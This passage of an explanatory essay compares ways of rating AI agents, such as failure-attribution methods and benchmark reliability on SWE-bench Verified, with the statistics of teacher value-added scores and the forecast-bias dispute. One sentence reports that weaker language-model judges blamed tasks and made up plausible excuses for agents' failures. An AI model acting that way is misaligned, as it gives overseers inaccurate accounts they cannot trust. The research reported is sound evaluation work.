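Methods have improved a lot since 2025. Liao and colleagues' EMFA finds the point where the failure becomes visible and traces backwards through the information that led there. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress. This leaves at most four possible causes. For each one, a language model judges whether a small repair would have prevented the failure.

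Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small model to score how likely each agent and step is to be at fault. They trained it on TracerTraj, a collection of failed runs from *AgenTracer* (2026), whose labels come from replaying runs and planting errors in them. They also tried giving ASCon's scores to larger models as hints.

| Method | Test set | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
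|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| EMFA | Who&When, automatic teams | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| EMFA | Who&When, hand-designed team | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Who&When | 58.7 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's hints | Who&When | 67.4 | 43.5 |
| ASCon | Who&When | 45.7 | 20.1 |
| ASCon | TracerTraj | 81.0 | 63.3 |
| Chen and colleagues' search, full records | TraceElephant | 65.9 | 30.3 |
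| The same with reruns | TraceElephant | 66.7 | 33.3 |

Across all of Who&When, EMFA identifies the right agent in about 69% of failures and the right step in about 45%. Step accuracy has roughly tripled, but the best methods still get the step wrong more than half the time.

Some figures in the table probably overstate how well the methods work. ASCon found the right step in 63% of runs like the ones it trained on, but in only 20% of the unfamiliar Who&When runs. EMFA's results come from GPT-4o, and all three newer open models that Liao and colleagues tried instead did worse. Different papers can also report quite different results for the same method. AgenTracer's small trained model names the right agent in about 64% of Who&When failures according to the figures that Liao and colleagues quote, but in 50% according to ASCon's comparison.

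Researchers can avoid the problem of disagreeing experts by planting errors, because they know which step they spoiled. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs, each of which repeats a successful run exactly up to some point and then adds one error. This design gives each run a single known cause, which makes the labels trustworthy, but it leaves out failures with two causes or none, and those are the ones that make blame hard to assign.

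### Choosing and repairing parts

A company choosing among five models for each of three roles in a pipeline has 125 possible combinations, and running each on 100 tasks would take 12,500 runs. Rating each model in each role would require only 15 ratings. Supporters of rating only whole systems can answer that the company should test just the few combinations it is seriously considering, but it will probably use ratings of the individual models to choose them.

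The whole-system view also leaves unclear where the system ends. A pipeline's results depend on the company that uses it, for instance on how clearly its staff write requests and whether anyone checks the output. If an agent has no separate worth because its results depend on the rest of the pipeline, then the pipeline has no separate worth either. In practice, people rate whatever they can buy or replace as a unit, and for many of them that unit is a model.

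Developers also object that they can't tell from a pass rate of 60% what to fix. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of research on teams of agents, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) say that efforts to improve such teams lack direction without reliable diagnosis.

Diagnosis can be useful even when it is often wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, cites a 2025 method that found the right step only 36.2% of the time. The repairs it suggested, once tested, raised task success by an average of 22.4%. A developer who gets a wrong suggestion can try it, see no improvement and move on. Experts in the study by In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes to work through one run of the hand-designed team, so a suggestion that is right about a third of the time can save a lot of reading. The guide still advises keeping people involved in assigning blame.

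Partial agreement can help in the same way. In and colleagues rank the steps in each run by how many experts marked them, so a developer can start with the steps all three chose. They also had language models do the task three times each and ranked the steps by how often the models picked them. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the experts' ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-designed team, where random guessing scored 0.13, and 0.79 on automatic teams, where random guessing scored 0.31. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. Their measure is more forgiving because it gives partial credit for near misses, but it is closer to how a developer would use the results.

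Zhang and colleagues found that blame is also more reliable when added up over many runs than when assigned for a single failure. A developer could use these totals to see which kinds of agent cause the most failures. In Chen and colleagues' counts, agents that browse the web, edit files or do other practical work caused around half of the failures or more, while planning and coordinating agents caused 18% to 29%.

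Adding up judgments doesn't remove their bias, though. *Verifying the Verifiers*, a 2026 paper, tested language models as judges of failed benchmark runs. The best judge, which could run code and tests while it investigated, agreed with people almost as well as people agree with each other. Weaker judges tended to blame the task instead of the agent, and made up plausible excuses for what the agent had done. Early mistakes are also harder to find, so counting mistakes could make an agent that works mostly at the start, such as a planner, look better than it is.

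A developer choosing what to fix next can tolerate these errors, because testing the fix will reveal most of them. Someone who uses such counts to publish a rating or drop a model usually has no test that would reveal them.

Single numbers can also help with training, despite Ben-Gal and Tong's proof. In their experiments, several agents each answered a maths problem and a router chose one answer to submit. Rewarding only the agent whose answer was chosen can reward an agent that made no difference. Suppose two agents both have the right answer and the router picks agent 1 80% of the time. Agent 1 would collect 80% of the reward, though removing it would change nothing. Ben-Gal and Tong instead rewarded each agent for the difference its presence made. In 24 of 30 comparisons with teams of nine, agents trained this way did better than agents that all received the team's reward. With three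 agents, a similar signal brought no improvement. The nine agents worked separately on the same problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would help a planner and a coder that depend on each other.

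## How much of a score is noise

Suppose two agents would each pass half of all tasks in the long run, and each attempts its own random set of 100 tasks. Their pass rates will differ by 10 points or more about 18% of the time, even though the agents are equally good. The standard error of each pass rate is 5 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. If a team tests ten such agents, the top score will on average be nearly 8 points above that agent's true pass rate.

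Giving both agents the same tasks removes some of this noise, because neither agent can draw an easier set than the other. If each agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 50 easy tasks and a 10% chance of passing each of 50 hard ones, the standard error of the difference falls to 4.2 points. A gap of more than 10 points then appears only about 2% of the time.

How noisy a score is depends on what would change if someone repeated the measurement. For an agent, rerunning the same tasks changes less than drawing new ones. For a teacher, a repeat could change the pupils, the year or the test questions, and estimates of noise differ a lot depending on which of these a researcher allows to vary.

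### Teachers' scores from one year to the next

The simplest check for noise is to compare a teacher's score with the same teacher's score a year later. Koedel and colleagues report correlations from 0.18 to 0.64 across studies, and much of the difference comes from the choice of model. Models like the basic equation, which include pupils' traits and their test scores from the year before, give correlations of 0.47 to 0.64. Adding a separate constant for each school, so that a score compares a teacher only with colleagues at the same school, lowers the correlation to between 0.18 and 0.33. In one study that instead added a constant for each pupil, which compares teachers who taught the same children, the correlation was 0.29.

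These stricter models use less of the data. To rank teachers in different schools, a model with school constants has to rely on the few teachers who changed schools. If a teacher worked at school A and then at school B, the model can use that teacher's results to compare colleagues at A with those at B. Any luck in those results affects the whole comparison.

A higher year-to-year correlation doesn't mean that a model is better. If a school helps its pupils through something the equation leaves out, such as an excellent head teacher, its teachers will get undeserved credit every year. That makes their scores steadier but less accurate. School constants remove this error, but they also remove real differences between teachers when good teachers gather in certain schools. The correlation can't show which effect is larger.

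Each extra year of data helps less than the last. Koedel and colleagues cite a study in which using more than three years added little to predictions of a teacher's future results. A simple calculation shows why. If scores from any two years have a correlation of 0.4, the average of two years has a correlation of 0.48 with the following year's score. Three years give 0.52, four give 0.54, and an unlimited number would give only 0.63, because the following year's score is noisy too. Drift also makes older results less useful.

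Some of the change in a teacher's score between years is real, but researchers can't tell a good year from a lucky class with the usual data. Koedel and colleagues note that they would need pupils to take several tests of the same material on different days, which schools rarely arrange. The equivalent for an agent is to run the same tasks again a few days later.

### Teachers' "effects" on height

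Teachers can't make their pupils taller, so a value-added model applied to height should find no teacher effects. Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, using data on more than 360,000 New York City pupils in grades 4 and 5 between 2007 and 2010. Schools there measure pupils' height every year as part of a fitness assessment. The researchers ran the usual equation with height in place of test scores, adjusting for the previous year's height, age, sex and other traits.

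In the simpler models, a teacher one standard deviation above average appeared to add about 0.22 standard deviations to fourth graders' height, or roughly two thirds of an inch. The matching figures were 0.29 for maths and 0.26 for English. Bitler and colleagues had already shrunk all of these estimates, which is the usual correction for noise, but the false effect on height remained.

One possible cause is sorting. If certain teachers regularly got children who were about to grow quickly, the model would attribute the growth to those teachers. The researchers found little sign of this. More than 60% of schools seemed to group pupils by their earlier maths results, but only about 10% by height. A teacher whose class grew a lot one year was no more likely than others to have a fast-growing class the next. The correlation between teachers' scores in different years was close to zero or slightly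 negative for height, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for maths.

The researchers then tested how much of the variation in height could come from chance in which children each teacher got. They randomly shuffled the pupils among the teachers 499 times and reran the model each time. The shuffled data still produced teacher "effects" on height, but with a standard deviation of only about 0.05. So most of the 0.22 came from something that affected whole classes in a single year. The data don't show what it was, but it could be a shared measuring error, for example if one class kept their shoes on.

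Bitler and colleagues also used models with a separate term for each class, which count as the teacher's effect only what the same teacher's classes have in common across years. The false effect on height fell to zero in most versions, and to about the level of the shuffled data in the version that allows for drift, which Chetty and colleagues use. For maths and English, effects of 0.09 to 0.20 remained, compared with 0.21 to 0.34 in the simpler models. This drop suggests that the simpler models' estimates for maths and English had also included some class-wide luck.

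Suppose, for illustration, that the variance of teachers' lasting effects is 0.02, the variance of class-wide luck is 0.03, and the luck of individual pupils adds 0.02 to the variance of a class average. With one class per teacher, the true reliability is 0.02 / 0.07, or 0.29. A model without a class term counts class-wide luck as part of the teacher's effect, so it estimates the reliability as 0.05 / 0.07, or 0.71, and shrinks the scores far too little.

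The study therefore supports research that separates out class-wide luck, such as that of Chetty and colleagues, more than it supports the scores that school districts calculate. Districts rarely use models with a class term because these models need several years of data for each teacher, and officials usually want to know how a teacher did this year.

### Which questions the test asked

As Koretz's example of the algebra teacher showed, the questions on a test can suit one teacher better than another. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2025), in *Item-Level Heterogeneity in Value Added Models*, measured how much this matters. Most value-added models use only each pupil's total score, so they can't show whether a teacher's effect varies from question to question. In simplified notation, the formula that Gilbert and colleagues use for the reliability of a teacher's score is

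*reliability = T / (T + TQ/q + P/p + e/(q × p))*

*T* is the variance of teachers' average effects, and *TQ* is how much a teacher's effect varies between questions beyond that average. *P* is the variance among pupils of the same teacher, and *e* is the luck in single answers. The test has *q* questions and the teacher has *p* pupils.

Suppose, ignoring *e*, that *T* is 4, *TQ* is 20 and *P* is 75, with 20 questions and 25 pupils. The three terms are then 4, 1 and 3, so the reliability is 4 / 8 = 0.50. A model that uses total scores can't separate the 4 from the 1, so it estimates the reliability as 5 / 8 = 0.63. With five questions, the true reliability would be 4 / 11 = 0.36 and the estimate 8 / 11 = 0.73. Adding pupils doesn't shrink the *TQ* term, because *TQ* is divided only by the number of questions. With 20 questions and an unlimited number of pupils, the true reliability would be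 0.80 and the estimate 1.

Gilbert and colleagues then looked at 16 test outcomes from eight American studies that had recorded every answer. The standard models overstated reliability by 0.09 on average, but the median was 0.04 because a few outcomes were much worse than the rest. For five of the 16, the overstatement was 0.10 or more. It was small for long tests. Most of the tests covered reading and vocabulary for young children, and in most cases the researchers rated schools instead of teachers, so the figures may not carry over to a state maths test.

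Scores also depend on how a test is marked. In *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Estimates to Test Scoring Decisions*, Gilbert, Soland and Domingue (2025) scored the same pupils' answers in different ways, such as by the share of correct answers or by methods that give more weight to questions that separate strong and weak pupils well. A typical teacher's or school's percentile rank varied by more than 20 points across the methods, and over half of the teachers and schools landed in more than one quarter of the ranking. Agent benchmarks involve similar choices, such as whether to count a run that timed out as a failure or leave it out. *Coding Agents Have Converged* warns that this choice can change a score noticeably.

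### Generalizability theory

In a 1972 book, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory, a general way to handle all these sources of noise. An evaluator first chooses what to rate, such as a teacher or a model, and lists the conditions that could have been different, such as the questions, the year or the scaffold. The evaluator then estimates how much each condition, and each combination of conditions, changes the results. Anything that could change the order of the things being rated counts as noise, unless the evaluator has decided that the rating should measure it.

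Hardy and colleagues applied this to AI agents. Their main data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton, and contain 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. They count a model run at two reasoning-effort settings as two models. The data cover few of the possible combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. But nine models appear on every benchmark, which lets Hardy and colleagues compare results across benchmarks.

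For ranking models on one benchmark, their formula has the same form as the one for teachers:

*reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + e/(t × s))*

*M* is the variance of models' lasting abilities. *MT* measures how much a model's advantage depends on the task, *MS* measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and *e* measures the remaining luck. Each model attempts *t* tasks in each of *s* scaffolds. Task difficulty has no term because hard tasks lower every model's results alike. Scaffold quality has none either because a good scaffold raises every model's results alike, as long as every model uses it.

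Extra tasks shrink only the terms that have *t* underneath. With an unlimited number of tasks, *MT/t* and *e/(t × s)* vanish, but *MS/s* stays as it was, and the formula becomes

*highest possible reliability = M / (M + MS/s)*

If *M* and *MS* are both 1, reliability can't go above 0.50 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two or 0.80 with four, however many tasks the evaluator runs. A model that happens to be good at one scaffold's way of editing files will have that advantage on nearly every task it attempts in that scaffold. Running another thousand tasks there would give a more precise estimate of the advantage, but wouldn't show whether the model would keep it in a different scaffold. Teacher scores have the same kind of limit, because adding pupils to a class doesn't average out luck that affects the whole class.

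When the aim is to rate a fixed pair of model and scaffold, the calculation changes. The differences between scaffolds, and the way each model suits its scaffold, become part of what the evaluator wants to measure. All the remaining noise gets smaller as the number of tasks grows. Hardy and colleagues calculated both kinds of reliability, and also the reliability for models if each benchmark had unlimited tasks of the same kind:

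| Benchmark | Model and scaffold pairs | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
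| Online Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The benchmarks rank fixed pairs of model and scaffold very reliably, at 0.935 to 0.994, while the reliability for models alone runs from 0.148 to 0.841. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, where agents handle customers' flight bookings, and by only 0.005 on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites. A company that will use a particular model in a particular scaffold can therefore trust these rankings much more than someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

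Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree between two scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce results from scientific papers, but only 0.151 on Online Mind2Web. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

### Spending a fixed budget of runs

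The same reasoning applies to benchmarks. A model may be unusually good at one benchmark's kind of task, and more tasks from that benchmark won't average this out. Hardy and colleagues therefore add terms for how much a model's advantage depends on the benchmark, and on the combination of benchmark and scaffold. Putting their central estimates into the extended formula gives these reliabilities for ranking models across different kinds of work:

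| Benchmarks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.84 |

Running one benchmark ten times as often, for 1,000 runs, adds only 0.01, while spreading those 1,000 runs over nine benchmarks adds 0.30. The researchers, who also account for uncertainty in the estimates, project a rise from about 0.44 to 0.75 for the same number of tasks. The gain from a second scaffold is less certain than the table suggests, because the estimate of how much models' advantages depend on the scaffold has a wide margin of error.

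The full set of runs on the nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues calculate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144. As a check, they repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random and ranked the models again. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking and agreed with it on the top model 83% of the time.

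A ranking can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, so the researchers also compared their adjusted model ratings with results on four other benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement with those benchmarks averaged 0.79 for the adjusted ratings and 0.46 for a simple average of each model's scores. The improvement appeared on all four benchmarks, but three of them shared only six or seven models with the leaderboard, and the margins of error included no improvement.

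Adding benchmarks doesn't automatically make ratings more reliable. When Hardy and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time, dropping CORE-Bench Hard lowered reliability by far the most, because it separates models best. Rankings were also more reliable than ordinary percentage scores on every benchmark, and for several benchmarks the reliability of the scores was close to zero. A new set of tasks or a new scaffold can raise every model's pass rate without changing the ranking, which matters if a company uses only models that pass 80% of tasks.

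These figures depend on which models are in the comparison. If every model is about equally good, *M* is small and reliability is low, however well designed the benchmark is. The same benchmark can clearly separate the models in a mixed group but barely distinguish the best ones from each other.

### The top of SWE-bench Verified

*Coding Agents Have Converged* tests this on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of 30 July 2026. The leaderboard had 134 entries, each a model in a scaffold, with a pass or fail recorded for each of the 500 tasks. The entries date from 2023 to 2025, so they don't include the best current agents.

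The top two entries each solved 396 tasks. They both solved the same 378 and both failed the same 86, so they differed on only 36, and each won 18 of those. Among the top ten, 285 tasks were solved by every entry and 51 by none. That leaves 164 tasks that can help to rank them. The researchers call this number the effective size of the benchmark for a given group of entries, and it falls quickly as the group narrows to the leaders:

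| Entries compared | Effective size (of 500 tasks) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| All 134 | 468 | 0.994 |
| Top 50 | 319 | 0.940 |
| Top 20 | 209 | 0.722 |
| Top 10 | 164 | 0.475 |

Reliability here is measured by KR-20, a standard statistic for pass-or-fail tests. Its value for all 134 entries is almost the same as the 0.993 that Hardy and colleagues found for model and scaffold pairs on a 50-task version of the benchmark. So the two studies agree, although one seems to show that the benchmark ranks pairs almost perfectly and the other that it can't rank the leaders. Both high values come from groups that include weak entries as well as strong ones.

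The researchers compared neighbours on the leaderboard using only the tasks on which the two entries got different results. If entry A alone solved *b* tasks and entry B alone solved *c*, the gap is probably more than luck when *b* and *c* differ by more than about 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*). Neighbours in the top thirty typically got different results on 61 tasks, so one would need to lead by more than about 15 tasks, but the typical lead was one task.

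This test separated none of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty, nor any pair up to five places apart. Of all 435 pairs in the top thirty, it separated 194, but only 41 after a correction for making so many comparisons. The method can find differences when they exist, since it separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the full SWE-bench test set, where 24 entries solved between 0.2% and 52.6% of the 2,294 tasks.

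The entries near the top mostly solve the same problems. For a typical pair of leading entries, the stronger one also solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. If the entries had solved random sets of tasks of the same size, this figure would be 77.4%. Removing the tasks that all entries solve or all entries fail would widen the spread in the top thirty from 8.8 to 18.7 percentage points, but it still wouldn't separate any neighbouring entries, because the statistical test already ignores those tasks.

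Adding more tasks of the same kind would be a very slow way to separate neighbouring entries. From the ten leading neighbouring pairs, excluding two exact ties, the researchers estimate that a typical pair would need about 26,000 tasks. The number falls sharply if the new tasks favour one entry. Suppose two entries differ on 54 of 500 tasks and one leads by about 11. The number of tasks needed is then (1.96² × 54) / 11², or about 1.7, times the present number, which is fewer than 900. The researchers therefore suggest choosing new tasks by whether they separate the leading entries.

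This test covers only luck in the choice of tasks. Each entry has one recorded result per task, so the data can't show how much rerunning the same agent would change its score. In five cases, teams submitted the same named scaffold and model more than once, and their best and worst results differed by 13, 15, 27, 41 and 116 tasks. Some of that was probably real change, since the submissions came from different dates. But the median difference, 27 tasks, is almost twice the 14-task gap between first and eighth place. An evaluator could measure luck between runs directly by entering one unchanged agent twice under different names, which would be the leaderboard's equivalent of the height study.

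The researchers propose publishing tiers instead of ranks. Their rule starts a tier with the highest entry and adds the next ones down until the test can separate one of them from the tier's leader. That entry then starts a new tier. For the top thirty, this gives three tiers:

| Tier | Tasks solved | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382–396 | 8 |
| 2 | 362–378 | 12 |
| 3 | 352–359 | 10 |

Tiers have the same weakness at their edges as Houston's rating bands. The last entry in the top tier solved 382 tasks and the first in the second tier solved 378, a difference the test can't distinguish from noise. With the correction for many comparisons, the rule gives two tiers, of 19 and 11 entries. The researchers warn that entries in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good, because a shared tier means only that the data don't separate them from the leader.

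Companies that build their own tests to choose a model usually have far fewer than 500 tasks. The researchers estimate that a test that gives each candidate a separate set of 100 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. Giving every candidate the same tasks can lower that figure, by an amount that depends on how often their results differ. The researchers advise companies to calculate the smallest difference their test can detect before they run it.

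## What happens when work is not assigned at random

Running more tasks makes a coder's pass rate less noisy, but if the coder always gets easy tasks, the rate will still overstate its ability. Teachers' scores have a similar problem when the same teachers get the same kinds of pupils every year. Economists argued for about a decade over how much harm this does, and their best estimates still differ by about 10 percentage points.

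### How sorting gets into a score

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, a comment on the work of Chetty and colleagues, splits the average residual of a teacher's class into four parts:

*class average = teacher's effect + lasting sorting + one year's sorting + noise*

Suppose a teacher is good with hyperactive children, so the principal gives her several every year. She raises her pupils' scores by 2 points more than an average teacher would. But the district doesn't record hyperactivity, and with an average teacher her pupils would finish 3 points below prediction, so her classes will average 1 point below it. Noise and one-off sorting will average out over time, but the 3-point shortfall won't. Shrinkage won't remove it either, because the formula keeps whatever is stable from year to year, and the shortfall is as stable as her own effect.

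Models of gains, which fix the weight on last year's score at 1, are especially prone to this bias. Rothstein found that pupils whose fourth-grade gain was one standard deviation above average tended to have a fifth-grade gain about 0.4 standard deviations below average, as their scores returned to their usual level. If a principal gives one teacher a class of pupils who have just had an unusually good year, a gains model will lower that teacher's rating because of this drop.

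Chetty and colleagues measure how much non-random assignment distorts ratings as forecast bias. Suppose a school assigns pupils at random to two teachers, one rated 0.10 standard deviations above the other. If the higher-rated teacher's pupils then score 0.10 higher, the rating has no forecast bias. If they score only 0.08 higher, each unit of rating corresponds to 0.8 units of achievement, so the coefficient is 0.8 and the forecast bias is 20%.

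### Next year's teacher and last year's learning

A fifth-grade teacher can't affect what pupils learned in fourth grade. Rothstein's *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010) used this fact to test three common value-added models on data from North Carolina. If schools assigned pupils to teachers as the models assume, a child's fifth-grade teacher would not predict the child's fourth-grade gain. But the models showed large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains. Fourth-grade gains varied almost as much between fifth-grade classrooms as fifth-grade gains did.

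The result got a lot of attention, and other researchers adopted the test. One pair used it to choose which school districts to study. But *Assessing the Rothstein Test* (Goldhaber and Chaplin, 2012) showed with algebra and simulations that a model can fail the test and still rate teachers correctly.

Suppose two pupils both score 50 in third grade, and in fourth grade one scores 60 and the other 54. For fifth grade, the principal puts everyone who scored above 57 into class A and the rest into class B. The pupil in class A gained 10 points in fourth grade and the pupil in class B gained 4, so class A's teacher seems to have added 6 points to learning that happened before the teacher met the pupil. But the sorting doesn't bias either teacher's rating if the fifth-grade equation adjusts properly for fourth-grade scores, because the principal looked at nothing else.

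Goldhaber and Chaplin agree that the test detects sorting. But they note that its result applies to current teachers only if schools sort pupils the same way in every grade, and that a biased model can also pass it. They also cite Koedel and Betts, who confirmed Rothstein's result for single-year scores but found no evidence of bias when each teacher's score came from several classes.

### Randomly assigned classes

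The direct way to measure forecast bias is to assign classes to teachers at random. Kane and Staiger did this in Los Angeles (*Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*, 2008). They first calculated teachers' value-added scores from earlier years. Then they took pairs of teachers in the same school and grade, assigned each pair's two classes to them at random, and compared the difference in the classes' results with the difference in the teachers' earlier scores. Scores that adjusted for pupils' prior results gave unbiased predictions, and adjusting for class averages as well made them more accurate.

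Kane and colleagues reported a second experiment, part of the Measures of Effective Teaching project, in *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (2013). It tested a rating that combined gains on state tests with pupil surveys and classroom observations, so it is less direct evidence about value-added scores alone.

Rothstein notes that the standard errors in these experiments are around 0.2 or higher. The margins below use 0.2, so the true ones are probably wider:

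| Experiment | Subject | Coefficient | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2008 | Maths | 0.85 | 0.46 to 1.24 |
| Los Angeles, 2008 | English | 0.99 | 0.60 to 1.38 |
| Measures of Effective Teaching, 2013 | Maths | 1.04 | 0.65 to 1.43 |
| Measures of Effective Teaching, 2013 | English | 0.70 | 0.31 to 1.09 |

All four margins include both a coefficient of 1, which would mean no forecast bias, and 0.7, which would mean a forecast bias of 30%. Before the second experiment, Rothstein had estimated from simulations that the coefficient plausibly lay between 0.6 and 1, and the experiments hardly narrowed that range. Averaging the four results would leave a margin of about 0.2 either way, even if they were independent.

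The teachers were also a select group. The National Council on Teacher Quality describes the Los Angeles sample as 78 pairs of National Board teachers (the National Board awards an advanced teaching certificate). The researchers had persuaded the teachers' principals to take part. Principals are probably more willing to swap classes between teachers they see as interchangeable. So a teacher who gets the hyperactive children every year is less likely to be in such an experiment, even though sorting affects her score most.

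### Following teachers who leave

Chetty and colleagues got much more precise estimates by using staff changes as a substitute for randomisation. Suppose a grade has four teachers with classes of equal size. If a teacher rated 0.20 standard deviations above average leaves and an average teacher replaces them, the grade's average rating falls by 0.05. If the ratings are accurate, the next group of pupils should score 0.05 standard deviations lower than the previous group.

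The design compares whole grades because a principal can steer pupils between the four classrooms without changing who is in the grade. It also leaves out both years' results when calculating the ratings. The main assumption is that the pupils don't change at the same time as the staff. Chetty and colleagues think this is plausible, since few parents would immediately move a child to another school because one teacher had left.

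They estimated the forecast bias at 2.6%, which was not statistically different from zero, with an upper bound of 9.1%. They then repeated the test with fewer adjustments in the value-added equation:

| What the equation adjusts for | Forecast bias |
|---|---|
| Prior scores, pupil traits, class and school averages | 2.6% |
| The pupil's own prior scores only | About 5% |
| No prior scores | Over 40% |

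If a rating does not adjust for pupils' earlier scores, a teacher rated 0.10 standard deviations above another would raise results by less than 0.06 standard deviations more. Nearly all the useful adjustment comes from each pupil's own earlier scores.

Chetty and colleagues also checked for sorting by family background, using tax records that the district didn't have. Richer parents' children got higher-rated teachers on average, but an extra $10,000 of income went with a difference of less than 0.0001 standard deviations. The link disappeared after they adjusted for the previous year's scores. They estimate that leaving out parents' traits adds at most 0.3% to the forecast bias. One reason may be that 85% of the variation in teacher quality is within schools, and parents have less say over their child's teacher than over the school.

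Results were similar elsewhere. Rothstein ran the original study's programs on North Carolina data and got a coefficient of 1.03, compared with 0.957 for the same version of the test in New York. A team in Los Angeles also got 1.03, with a slightly different version of the test.

### The dispute over staff changes

Rothstein reproduced the result but didn't believe the design was valid. If staff changes were as good as random, a change in the average rating of a grade's teachers should be unrelated to how well its pupils did the year before. But in North Carolina, when the average rating rose by 0.10, the pupils' scores from the previous year were 0.014 higher. Researchers found a stronger link in New York and Los Angeles, using slightly different versions of the test. So some of the improvement that seemed to come from better teachers may have come from better-prepared pupils. After Rothstein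 adjusted for earlier scores, the coefficient fell from 1.03 to between 0.89 and 0.93.

In their 2017 reply in the same journal debate, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff argue that the link can appear even when the design is valid, because test results from the same year go into both the teachers' ratings and the pupils' prior scores. Suppose a school's maths lessons happen to match the 1993 test unusually well. That year's fourth graders get high scores, and so do the pupils of the school's fifth-grade teacher, whose rating goes up. The teacher leaves the grade after 1994. In 1995 the grade's average rating falls, because the 1993 results didn't raise the replacement's rating. The average prior score of the fifth graders falls too, because they took the fourth-grade test in 1994, while the previous group took it in 1993. Both averages fall even though the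 two groups of pupils are equally able.

To check this, Chetty and colleagues dropped teachers who had moved between grades within a school. In New York, the link with earlier scores fell from 0.171 to 0.031, and the estimated forecast bias didn't change significantly. In response, Rothstein replaced prior scores with a prediction from age, ethnicity, poverty and other traits that luck on a test can't change. The link was much smaller, at 0.035, but still clearly different from zero. Chetty and colleagues replied that they found no such link in New York when they used parents' characteristics, including income.

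The other argument is about teachers who have no rating because they appear in the data for only one year. Ratings were missing for 16% of teacher observations in New York and 27% in North Carolina. Chetty and colleagues left these teachers and their pupils out. Rothstein objects that the comparison then no longer covers the whole grade, so sorting between classrooms can affect it again. When he put the missing classes back and gave their teachers the average rating, zero, the link between staff changes and pupils' traits disappeared and the coefficient was between 0.83 and 0.90.

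Chetty and colleagues think that replacing missing ratings with zeros causes the lower figure. The quality of teachers in the same school has a correlation of about 0.2, so if a teacher rated −0.10 leaves and the replacement has no rating, the replacement's true value will on average be about −0.02. Entering zero makes the data show a rise of 0.10 when the true rise is 0.08, so the coefficient will be 0.8 even if every existing rating is perfect. In their simulation, with 20% of ratings missing, this lowered a true coefficient of 1 to 0.93.

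They prefer to use only the grades where every teacher has a rating, which gives estimates of 0.99 in New York, 1.08 in North Carolina and 0.97 in Los Angeles. Rothstein replies that this leaves less than a third of the grades in New York and North Carolina, and that the estimates are imprecise. Their standard errors are about 0.045, so even an estimate of 0.99 is consistent with a forecast bias of nearly 10%, but not with the 15% that Rothstein thinks is the best estimate.

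In practice the two sides disagree little. Chetty and colleagues say all the studies agree that at least 86% of the difference between teachers' scores is real. That figure is slightly high, since Rothstein's preferred coefficient is about 0.85. The gap matters little to a district estimating what it would gain from using the scores, because a forecast bias of 15% lowers the expected gain by 15%.

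### Small forecast bias, large errors for some teachers

Forecast bias is an average over all teachers, so it can be small while many individual scores are wrong. In Rothstein's notation, slightly simplified, the coefficient is

*coefficient = (V + C) / (V + W + 2C)*

*V* is the variance of teachers' true effects and *W* is the variance of lasting sorting. *C* is the covariance between the two, which is negative if better teachers tend to get harder pupils. If *V* is 1 and *C* is 0, a coefficient of 0.85 means that *W* is about 0.18. The typical error from sorting is the square root of *W*, about 0.42 times the typical difference between teachers.

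Now suppose that better teachers get harder pupils, with a correlation of −0.3, and that *W* is 0.09. *C* is then −0.3 × 1 × 0.3 = −0.09, and the coefficient is 0.91 / 0.91 = 1. The forecast bias is zero, but sorting still moves a typical teacher's score by 0.3 times the typical difference between teachers. The errors cancel on average because sorting makes good teachers look worse and bad ones look better. Rothstein cites a study that estimated the correlation at −0.3 in North Carolina. With that correlation and a coefficient of 0.85, he calculates that *W* is nearly 35% of *V*.

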